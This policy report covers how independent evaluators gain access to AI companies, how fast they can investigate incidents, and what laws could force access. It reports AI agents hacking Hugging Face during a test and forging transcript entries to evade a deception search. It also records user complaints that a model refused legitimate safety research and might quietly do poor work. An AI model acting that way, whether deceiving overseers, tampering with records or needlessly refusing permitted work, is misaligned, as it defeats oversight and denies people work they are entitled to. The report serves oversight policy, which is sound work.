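Less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI and Apollo were disputing how much access Apollo would get. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole of Apollo's assignment. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected that talks were still going on. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 5 December that the talks were continuing.

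Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. If Meinke's description is right, Nightingale has a good argument. Records from part of one model's training might help Apollo test whether that training rewarded subversion, but they could not show whether any model had attempted subversion while staff were using it.

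Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one run and widen Apollo's access later, as it plans to do with METR. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages. But its announcement promised "selected" models and checkpoints, in the plural, for the first stage. "Selected" also let OpenAI decide how many to provide. A list of named models, dates and types of record would have put Apollo in a stronger position.

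Even before this dispute, the pilots fell short of what Altman had promised. Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo had also said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions, but pointed out that OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

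Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both statements can be true of a pilot much narrower than the original promise. Access to raw reasoning, unreleased models and training records is more than outside evaluators normally get, but it is less than employees have, since they can usually ask a colleague a question without getting the company's approval first.

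### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic does not pay METR for its work at the company. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks.

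A company cannot use payment to pressure evaluators who take no fee, but they still need it to invite them back. METR admitted after the Hugging Face investigation that concern about being invited back had influenced some of its wording. The pressure may be greater for an organisation that has six people inside a company and has built its plans around keeping them there. Transluce hopes for broader access to OpenAI in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while its next project depends on the company it is assessing.

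The companies also influence who does the work. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to vet people before showing them unreleased models, but it could also use this power to keep out a critic. The public would be unlikely to hear about it unless the evaluator had the right to report rejections.

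Goodfire raises a more direct conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI might try to buy Goodfire again, which gives Goodfire a reason to impress it. Mowshowitz thinks the project looks much like contract work.

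This conflict of interest need not make Goodfire's research worse. If its tools find a dangerous tendency during training, OpenAI has good reason to want to know. The conflict matters when OpenAI and the public disagree about whether the problem is fixed, because the public would have good reason to doubt Goodfire. A second interpretability team with no commercial interest in OpenAI could check Goodfire's most important results if OpenAI gave it access to the same activations.

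Critics of Anthropic's arrangement have pointed to failures in the auditing industry and called for stronger government regulation. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both groups work among the staff and look for trouble early, but METR lacks a bank examiner's authority because it works at Anthropic by the company's invitation and does not answer to a regulator.

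### Seven questions to settle beforehand

Charnock, Williams and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. They finished their paper in September, before either company had announced its terms, so the questions offer a standard that was not written to fit the later agreements.

| Question | What the paper recommends | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and alignment | Mainly alignment and monitoring |
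| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the access of employees doing similar work | From selected models and records, and in some cases approved staff |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks |
| When do assessments happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | In agreed phases |
| What terms govern the work? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance | Separate terms for each assessor |
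| What do evaluators publish? | A detailed report at least every three months | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | To a senior safety employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | Transluce can go to executives and a board committee |

Under the paper's options, a company could invite evaluators only when it chooses or let them arrive unannounced, and it could publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report. The authors accept flexible visits at regular intervals, with extra ones after incidents, only as an interim step. They prefer continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly, and evaluators need to check whether a repair still works.

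The paper's rule on refusals would have helped Apollo. Under that rule, a company should give evaluators any extra information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them the reason. Transluce's terms instead put the burden on the evaluator, because OpenAI decides on each request. The paper also calls for the company to publish a plan for acting on the recommendations and to report its progress.

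Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that embedded work takes up staff time, exposes trade secrets, and may uncover misconduct that harms the company's reputation or creates legal problems. The safeguards they suggest, such as keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, can weaken an assessment. An evaluator who sees only the relevant department is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope, and finding such problems is one of the main reasons to work on site.

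### Would these evaluators be faster in an emergency?

The GovAI paper argues that embedded assessments can speed up the response to an incident, because the two sides have already agreed on access and the evaluators know the company's systems. When it came out, the only examples were METR's three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI. Neither involved a standing agreement, so the claim was a reasonable prediction without direct evidence.

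The Hugging Face investigation shows roughly how much time a standing agreement could save. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR nine days after discovering that its agents were responsible. The investigators finished their last visit on day 27, and the public got the reports on day 37. Terms agreed beforehand could have saved most of the first nine days, and narrower redaction rights could have saved part of the last week. The largest delay was the 18 days of visits, when the investigators repeatedly found that they had too few transcripts. A signed agreement alone would not have fixed that, because they also needed accounts to search the records themselves and enough experience of OpenAI's systems to know what to search for.

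METR now has much of this at Anthropic. If one of Anthropic's agents attacked another company, METR's staff could probably start reading records and questioning people the same day, and METR can publish on incidents. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic also suggests that familiarity with a company helps evaluators work quickly. The assessment addressed a question about the whole company, and METR published it only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. The two organisations had already worked together on several reviews over the previous year, though METR may also have begun collecting evidence before the announcement.

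The advantage would be smaller at OpenAI. Suppose an unreleased model did something dangerous while all four projects were under way. METR's agreed work covers one training run, which might not be the one that produced the model. Transluce could not publish results about the model. Goodfire might be able to examine the model's activations, but would report mainly to OpenAI. Apollo's remit comes closest to the problem, but Apollo and OpenAI cannot agree on how much Apollo can investigate. Because OpenAI has already chosen the assessors, it could widen any of these agreements within hours, but only if it wanted to.

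A crisis can also make a company negotiate faster. OpenAI agreed terms with METR in nine days in July, but took 65 days to go from Altman's pledge to announcing the four pilots. The quick agreement left out the causes of the attack and OpenAI's own conduct, and investigators eager to start have little time to negotiate a wider scope. Agreeing terms in a calm period should therefore widen an investigation's scope as well as speed it up, provided the terms are specific. Within weeks of signing an agreement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about its meaning, though nobody was waiting for an urgent answer at the time.

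Companies could avoid much of this by adding an incident clause to each agreement. The clause would list the events that trigger it and automatically extend the evaluators' access to every model involved, along with the relevant logs, checkpoints and staff. It would also lift any ban on publishing results about internal models, subject to narrow redactions. If the evaluators need to find out whether a model recognised a test or concealed its aims, the clause should give them tools for reading and changing the model's activations. They should have tried these tools on an older model beforehand.

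Even with such a clause, few people would be available. METR has six employees at Anthropic and is also one of the four assessors at OpenAI. If both companies had serious incidents in the same week, for example because attackers targeted both, METR would have to split a small team or leave one investigation to others.

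## How fast could access be extended to many more researchers?

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed terms with METR for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR's three investigators started work in OpenAI's offices at 6:30 that evening. This suggests that a willing company can admit a few people it already knows within hours. But most researchers have never seen an AI company's records and have no agreement with one. Each newcomer also needs help from staff who are busy with the emergency.

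Within a week, a company could probably give hundreds of outside researchers a better model to work with, because they would need little more than accounts and computing power. Letting outsiders study the company's own models and records would take longer, and the company might be able to usefully host only a few dozen people during a month-long crisis.

### Seven steps before useful work begins

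| Step | What delays it | What the two sides can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to admit outsiders | Managers are handling the emergency, and nobody has clear authority to say yes | Which events count, and who decides |
| Contract and publication terms | Lawyers negotiate scope, secrecy and redactions | A signed agreement with deadlines |
| Vetting | The company checks each person for security risks and conflicts of interest | A list of approved people |
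| Accounts and secure workspace | Staff have to find laptops and rooms and set permissions | Dormant accounts and reserved equipment |
| Computing power and rate limits | Standard limits are too low, and safeguards block the work | Reserved capacity and a model with fewer refusals |
| Briefing by staff | The people who know most are fixing the problem | Named contacts, deputies and written guides |
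| Learning the systems | The records are unfamiliar and have gaps | Practice on an old incident |

Some of these steps can happen at the same time. Suppose the decision takes one day, the contract seven, vetting five, accounts three, computing power two, briefing one and learning the systems four. One after another, they take 23 days. If the company handles the contract, vetting, accounts and computing power at the same time, those four take only as long as the slowest, the contract, and useful work begins after 1 + 7 + 1 + 4 = 13 days. Settling those four beforehand cuts the delay to six days. If the researchers also know the company's systems already, it falls to two.

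The contract also has to cover how the work ends. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through for any reason. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a company pull out before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to sign, but the company would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst.

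Reviewing drafts can also take a long time. The investigators published 28 days after their first evening at OpenAI, and OpenAI had a draft to review for about ten of those days. The longest wait ran from 7 to 12 August, when OpenAI's staff were also checking how complete the transcripts were. For the risk report, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before publication to inform them, not to seek their approval. A fixed review period would suit an emergency better than repeated rounds of comments with no deadline.

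Vetting and equipment should be easier to prepare. Charnock and colleagues point out that setting up an outside evaluator takes much the same work as setting up a new employee, which large companies do all the time. They also describe European Central Bank inspections, for which a bank must provide a lockable office, individual workstations and read-only access to the relevant systems. An AI company could keep these ready. Without such preparation, access may be slow even after an agreement is signed. Transluce announced its pilot with OpenAI on 13 November, but access was due to start only in early December.

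Investigators may also need accounts that do not identify them as company staff. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes tests in which Transluce changed only who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously. An investigator who logs in as an employee could therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

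Outside researchers need briefings from company staff even when the documents are good. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Investigations therefore depend on a few insiders. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and by early October OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, according to NPR. If a company names only one contact, outsiders may lose their main source of knowledge about its systems when that person leaves.

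Paperwork does the least to speed up learning a company's systems. OpenAI's transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. The company said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power it had, so METR's team worked out approximate times during its second visit. The team also spent part of its first visit building tools for reading transcripts. A company could save investigators days by recording the time of every action, and investigators could bring tools they have already tested on the company's file formats.

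The investigators lost some evidence because their access ended when they left the building. They had forgotten to copy several passages of reasoning, and they no longer knew which agent had written one passage in their report. They also could not confirm the details of other episodes they added to the report after leaving. Read-only access to their own notes and evidence until publication would have prevented this.

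### How long access took in 2026

| Period measured | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Hugging Face attack to the investigators' first visit | 13 July to 29 July | 16 |
| End of the attack to nearly complete transcripts | 13 July to 15 August | 33 |
| End of the attack to the public report | 13 July to 26 August | 44 |
| Anthropic's pledge to the announcement that METR had started | 12 September to 15 October | 33 |
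| OpenAI's pledge to signed agreements | 12 September to 16 November | 65 |
| OpenAI's pledge to Transluce's access | 12 September to early December | About 80 |

For the first seven of the 16 days, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. A standing agreement would not have shortened that part of the delay, but better monitoring might have.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman made their pledges on the same day, but Anthropic had outsiders at work a month before OpenAI had signed its agreements. Anthropic started with METR, which already knew the company well, while OpenAI was negotiating with four organisations. This suggests that access can be arranged faster with outsiders who already know the company, though the two companies may also have differed in how much they wanted to let outsiders in.

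METR's *Frontier Risk Report* reportedly took 18 weeks. It covered four companies, and METR was not responding to an emergency, so it is a better guide to how long a thorough study takes than to how fast one could start. An agency that asked for a similar study at the start of a 30-day crisis would get it about three months after the crisis ended.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

METR had three people at OpenAI for six days, or 18 person-days. They had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, or 72 per person per day. They used about $400,000 of API credits, or $22,000 per person-day, which is several times what a skilled researcher earns in a day.

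Nobody could have read the transcripts at that pace. METR does not publish their average length, but if they averaged 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, each would take 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. All 1,300 would take 325,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work. Even with 300 more people, AI analysis would still have been necessary.

The rate limit determined how often the team's AI agents could go through the material. On the same assumption, the whole set was 6.5 billion tokens. METR searched it 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts.

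| Limit in tokens per minute | One search | Twelve searches |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million (first visit) | 2.7 hours | 32.5 hours |
| 180 million (second visit) | 36 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| 400 million (third visit) | 16 minutes | 3.3 hours |

Under the first limit, the 12 searches would have taken most of a two-day visit, leaving little time to revise a search and run it again. METR needed to do that because its early search for deception missed the agents' forged transcript entries.

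Once the limit was high enough, the team had too few people to read the results. For three of the 12 searches, including those on large joint projects and on how the agents organised themselves, it did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis. A few more researchers could have covered these searches and caught more of the AI analysts' mistakes, some of which the team did not notice for some time.

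A company that admits more investigators therefore has to provide more computing power too. On the last visit, each investigator's share of the limit was about 133 million tokens a minute. To give 30 people the same share, OpenAI would have to reserve about 4 billion tokens a minute. If they worked for 28 days and used credits at METR's rate, they would need about $19 million in credits, nearly twice the US testing centre's annual budget. A company could supply the credits for free, as OpenAI did, but it might have to take computing power away from customers or its own researchers.

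### An illustrative model of a 30-day crisis

A simple formula shows how much a delay costs:

useful days = N × (T − L).

Outside researchers can't help if the crisis ends before they are ready to do useful work. The number of company staff available to support them also limits how many can help. If *S* staff are available and each can support *k* outsiders, at most *k* × *S* outsiders can work usefully.

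The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 16-day delay, which comes from the Hugging Face investigation. Suppose ten insiders can each support two outsiders, so *N* is 20.

| Length of crisis | Useful days if L = 16 | Useful days if L = 2 | Gain from preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 240 | All of it |
| 20 days | 80 | 360 | 4.5 times |
| 30 days | 280 | 560 | 2 times |
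| 60 days | 880 | 1,160 | 1.3 times |

In a 30-day crisis, cutting the access delay from 16 days to two would help as much as doubling the number of researchers, because each researcher would have 28 days to work instead of 14. In a shorter crisis, cutting the delay would help more than doubling the number. In a 14-day crisis, unprepared researchers would get access too late to help, however many there were.

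Preparation can also raise the limit on *N*. Outsiders who already know the systems ask fewer basic questions, so each insider might support four of them instead of two. That would allow 40 researchers in the 30-day crisis, with a total of 1,120 useful days, four times as many days as with no preparation. In the Hugging Face investigation, three outsiders spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Some of those conversations were probably short, but the estimate of two newcomers per insider may still be optimistic.

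Sixteen days is a low estimate of the delay in that investigation, because the team started work on day 16 but did not have nearly complete transcripts until day 33. If useful work began only then, a 30-day crisis would already have ended. Two days is also a low estimate, because a company needs time to discover that it has a problem. If discovery takes seven days, as it did in July, and access takes two more, *L* is nine and the 20 researchers get 420 useful days in total.

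The formula wrongly treats every researcher and every day as equally valuable. It can overstate the value of adding researchers, because the twentieth may mostly repeat what the first five found. It can also understate the value of starting early, because an early finding can be worth far more than a late one if it stops the company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Access to models as research labour

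Outside researchers also want the strongest models as assistants, whatever they are studying. In July 2026, a forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, argued that safety researchers, auditors and others working for a good future should be able to use models as capable as those company employees use. The post lists five possible causes of a gap, starting with the one its author considers most serious:

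1. The company never releases its best model, or gives it only to selected partners.
2. The company releases the model well after its own staff start using it.
3. The public version has refusals and filters that the internal version lacks.
4. Outsiders cannot afford to use the model as heavily as insiders do, or they run into rate limits.
5. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the model or otherwise adapt it to their work.

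The author guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Insiders' resulting advantage might grow from 2 to 60 times the speed of software research without AI, a guess based on a forecast of how much AI will speed up that research.

| Date | With the best internal model | With a model 3 months older | With a model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
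| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

The same three-month lag puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage in each successive row because progress accelerates in the forecast. Insiders are 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in the first row, about nine times as fast in the second and 20 times as fast in the third. These numbers depend heavily on the forecast. The author expects the real gap to be smaller than the table shows, because AI speeds up many outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

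In the crisis model, a better AI assistant multiplies the useful days. The author guesses that giving outsiders the insiders' AI model would be like adding 40% more researchers in June 2028, and like having nine times as many in February 2029. This is why the author thinks equal access might be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff at outside organisations. But the multiplier applies only to work that researchers can safely leave to an AI model. METR's AI analysts read far faster than people, but the investigators still had to spend time checking them.

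The author estimated a chance of perhaps 10% that the mid-2026 models would be the last generation on general sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers still have to wait for better models, though, and the delay matters more in an emergency. In normal times they can wait three months, but a 30-day crisis will be over by then.

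### When safeguards block safety research

The post's author did not expect safeguards to contribute much to the gap, because they had seen no complaints from outside safety researchers. Several people then complained in the comments. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for their team's work on AI control, which aims to limit the harm an untrustworthy model could do. The commenter had run into this with Claude Opus 4.8 and understood that Claude Fable refused a wider range of work.

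Another researcher, who works on strategy at the research organisation Forethought, was blocked "reasonably often" in about five days of using Fable, just for reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. Two people reported trouble when they asked about a Forethought paper on AI that improves itself. They could not tell whether a filter on AI research or one on biology had stopped them, because the question compared AI training with the human brain. Someone else found Fable unusable for research on training language models, even tiny ones, and worried that it might deliberately do poor work on requests it did not refuse.

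Others had no such trouble, including one researcher who had used about 2 million tokens on interpretability and unusual model designs without a refusal, while keeping the wording as neutral as possible. These few anecdotes come from people who chose to comment soon after a new model came out, so they don't establish how common the problem was or whether it persists. But they show that filters can stop work with no obvious connection to weapons or hacking, and that users may not be able to find out why.

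Some researchers can get exemptions. According to the comments, OpenAI and Anthropic both let outside organisations apply for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but one commenter knew of no similar programme for AI research. Commenters also said that METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release, while Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without its strict filters on AI research. Permission to test a model without safeguards may not cover other research.

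In an emergency, these refusals would come just when researchers most needed to discuss hacking, biology or how a model was trained. OpenAI had to lift its hacking filters for the Hugging Face investigators before they could analyse the attack properly. It could do this quickly for three people in its own offices. Hundreds of outsiders working elsewhere would need a faster way to prove who they are and what they are working on.

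Evaluators may also be reluctant to say publicly what access they lack. A METR employee wrote in the discussion that some details of METR's access were confidential, though METR would normally describe them in its report on a model. The employee expected METR to tell the government if poor access kept it from ruling out an imminent catastrophe. Some commenters defended such secrecy because special access attracts hackers, and because companies might grant less if other groups kept asking for the same access. Others replied that a company can easily ignore a few requests. Their argument is stronger in an emergency, because officials then need to know which tests no outsider has been able to run.

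### A few cleared groups or many?

The post lists many outsiders who might need better models, including evaluators, academic laboratories, forecasters, grantmakers and people who build defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. The author notes that one could instead believe that "3-5 high-priority orgs" would capture most of the value.

Who is right depends on how much less each additional group would contribute. Suppose 50 groups are ranked by how much they would contribute, starting with the largest. The first five provide 97% of the total if each group contributes half as much as the one before, but only about a quarter if each contributes 5% less than the one before.

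For work inside a company, the steeper decline is more realistic. Few organisations have investigated an AI company's records, and because staff time is limited, each inexperienced group may displace a better one. The companies have already made arrangements with some of the most experienced people, including those at METR and Apollo Research.

But three to five groups may not have all the skills an audit needs. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, since it cannot audit a role it does not understand. He also worried that auditors who share an office and social evenings with a company's staff will find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". If the same few groups visit every company, they may also miss the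 same kinds of problems at each one.

Broad access makes more sense when researchers only want a model as an assistant. They don't need a desk, a briefing or the company's records, so they take up little of insiders' time. Their projects also overlap less. One researcher might be a biologist preparing for a pandemic and another a programmer repairing vulnerable software, so the fiftieth group could still add a lot. The main constraints are computing power and the risk of misuse, which grows with every person who gets a model with fewer safeguards.

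A company could therefore set up two tiers. Perhaps 20 to 40 cleared people from several organisations would study its models and records, with a few places kept for specialists who do not normally visit. A much larger group would get the strongest model the company could safely share, with fewer refusals in each person's field. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* argued that the larger group matters because most of the best safety researchers will probably be outside the leading company when their work is most needed. Employees of other AI companies would also be outsiders.

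### What a standby agreement would contain

A company and several outside organisations could sign a standby agreement in a calm period and activate it in an emergency. Its main clause would automatically widen investigators' access after a serious incident, and much of the rest would cover logistics. The numbers below are suggestions based on the delays of 2026.

- **Decision.** One executive and a deputy have authority to activate the agreement, and must answer a request from the outsiders within 24 hours. The outsiders may publish the fact of a refusal.
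- **People.** The company clears about twice as many people as it expects to host, because some will be busy or have a conflict of interest. It repeats the checks every six months.
- **Equipment.** The company keeps laptops, a secure room and dormant accounts ready, and tests them regularly.
- **Computing power.** Ten investigators get a combined limit of at least 1.3 billion tokens a minute, which matches METR's last visit, and a model without filters that would block the investigation.
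- **Staff.** Each important system has two named contacts, who set aside fixed hours for questions.
- **Records.** The company maintains a guide to its logs, including what they leave out. For each dataset, it tells investigators how it selected the contents.
- **Publication.** The company has one week to request redactions, and less if the public needs an urgent warning. Investigators keep read-only access to their evidence until they publish, and may list what they asked for and did not get.
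- **Wider group.** A separate list names researchers who would get a stronger model or fewer refusals but no access to internal records.
- **Practice.** Twice a year, the two sides investigate an old incident together and measure how many days pass before the outsiders produce a useful result.

A company could reuse many of the protocols in OpenAI's November announcement, which cover scope, on-site security, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication.

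The practice sessions may be the most valuable item, because they would replace guesses about *L* and *k* with measurements. If ten outsiders need eight days to reproduce a finding the company has already made, the agreement isn't ready for a two-week crisis. The sessions would also reveal routine but serious problems, such as an expired account or a log that nobody can open.

### Objections to preparing in advance

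Security staff may object that every standing account gives attackers another way in. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen logins are among the most common ways into an organisation, and that leaked keys can remain valid for months. This risk is a good reason to keep accounts switched off until someone activates the agreement, and to restrict them to the company's own devices. It is a weaker argument against having an agreement at all, because a company that creates dozens of accounts in a hurry is more likely to make mistakes.

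Outside investigators also create legal risk for the company. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of Capital One, a bank that a court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company may fear that a frank investigation will become evidence against it, while a rival that lets no investigators in has no such report. The agreement could require investigators to tell the company about any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment. That would not remove the risk, and the company's lawyers might still advise against signing.

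Hosting outsiders takes staff away from the emergency. In the 30-day example, if each of the ten insiders spent a quarter of their time on outsiders for 28 days, the company would lose 70 days of work from some of its most knowledgeable people. Hosting could do more harm than good in the first two or three days, when those people may be trying to stop an attack. A sensible agreement would let the company start with a small team of outsiders but require it to admit the rest by a fixed date, so that it could not keep putting them off by saying it was too busy.

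Evaluators would also have to keep people available for emergencies that might not happen, although few organisations can do this work and all of them have other projects. Retainers could pay for that time, but money from AI companies would compromise the evaluators' independence, so philanthropists or governments would be better sources.

*Model access for third-parties* expresses doubt that outsiders can prepare usefully at all, because the obstacles keep changing. Before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the author would have expected poor security to be the main obstacle to access. But Anthropic chose the first outside users for their role in critical software and infrastructure, so a research group with perfect security would still have been left out. Later the obstacle seemed to be nationality, or possibly government approval. Senior employees at AI companies still told the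 author that better security was the most useful thing outsiders could work on.

This objection is persuasive against outsiders preparing alone, because a university group could spend a year earning a security certificate that no company had asked for. It is less persuasive against an agreement that makes the company state and update its requirements. A government could still impose a new condition during a crisis, such as limiting access to its own citizens. The company should therefore clear people from several countries and find out beforehand which officials would have to approve them.

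## Can a company be made to open its models in an emergency?

The United States has no federal law designed to let officials send independent researchers into an AI company after an incident. American officials can demand documents and testimony, and can pressure a company that wants to sell a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model itself and appoint outside experts to examine it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give licensed auditors a legal right to see a company's records and systems.

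An official who gets documents can learn what the company's staff knew and what their tests found. Investigators who can run the model can repeat an incident under different conditions. With a copy of the weights, they would depend far less on the company, but they would have to protect a file that many people would like to steal.

| | Who can demand access | To what | How fast | Can outside researchers take part? |
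|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, the model and source code | By a date the Commission sets | Yes, as appointed experts |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody; the state receives reports | Incident reports and risk summaries | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No provision |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditors | Whatever the annual audit covers | Once a year | As auditors |
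| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Licensed auditors; officials can order extra assessments | Records, staff and systems | "Timely", with no fixed number of days | As auditors or subcontractors |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nobody | Whatever the company agrees to show its auditor | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | If a company hires them |
| Subpoenas | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Documents and testimony | By a set date, unless the company goes to court | As the agency's consultants |

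### Europe's power over the model itself

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when documents are not enough to determine whether the company is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission must give a reason and a deadline when it requests access, which can be through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

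The Commission could argue that a tool for reading activations is a "technical means" under Article 92. The article does not mention weights, and the power is so new that its limits are untested. The outside experts must be independent of AI developers but do not need the company's invitation, so university researchers could take part. The article does not require the Commission to publish what they find.

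These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, between METR's first and second visits to OpenAI. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

The Commission would still have had trouble using Article 92 after the Hugging Face attack. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack. The Commission would have had a better case for examining GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

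The EU's code of practice covers outside evaluators in more detail, but companies choose whether to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they agree to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of them. The companies select the evaluators, so the code does not help a researcher they would rather keep out.

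### State laws and the incident that did not count

California's SB 53 gives officials information about models but no right to examine them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence because they have most of the expertise, and that government bodies then check their claims. The report recommends that California make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

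Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face hack did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm is reportable if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Deceiving the developer can be reportable even if nobody gets hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hacked a real company, but they did so during a hacking test and did not cause harm on that scale.

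Under a broader definition, California would have received only a report. State officials would still have needed OpenAI's permission to read the transcripts or run a model.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits. If an incident is equally likely at any time of year, the next audit will be six months away on average. The law could help more by ensuring that at least one outside auditor already knows the company when an incident begins.

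### What a subpoena can reach

Officials can issue a subpoena without showing that an event meets a legal definition of a safety incident. In late August, the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the hack, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

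With these powers, officials can get evidence that METR could not, such as internal messages and sworn testimony from managers. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff decided that suspicious activity was no reason to stop a test. Officials could use a subpoena to find out who made that decision and what they knew.

Subpoenas are much less useful for studying a model. They normally obtain things that already exist, so they cannot make a company run new experiments. An agency could in theory demand a copy of the weights, which already exist as a file. It would then need secure storage and enough computing power to run them, and the company would probably fight the demand in court. Even without such a fight, Alabama's subpoena came six weeks after the attack ended. Agencies can hire outside researchers as consultants, but the consultants usually cannot publish what they learn.

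In the first days of a crisis, a demand that a company preserve evidence may be more useful than a demand that it hand the evidence over. The preservation demand should name the model, its checkpoints and the agents' transcripts as well as documents.

### Pressure from the White House

The federal government has restricted AI models without any law on access. In June 2026, it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, according to Fortune (2026). It then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. A company that cannot sell its best model has a strong reason to answer officials' questions. But export controls do not give officials a right to inspect a model, and officials have less leverage over a model that only the company's own staff use.

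The government could have had more formal powers. The Next Web reports that a mandatory 90-day federal review became a voluntary 30-day window, and that collaboration replaced the authority to evaluate models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also made voluntary commitments in September under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors may start a month before they have standards to apply. The deadlines also don't settle what the auditors will be allowed to see, which is the most important question for a crisis.

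### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, ten days after the Hugging Face attack ended, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its strictest rules cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A company that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The auditor would have to report any material limit on its access and send the report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first.

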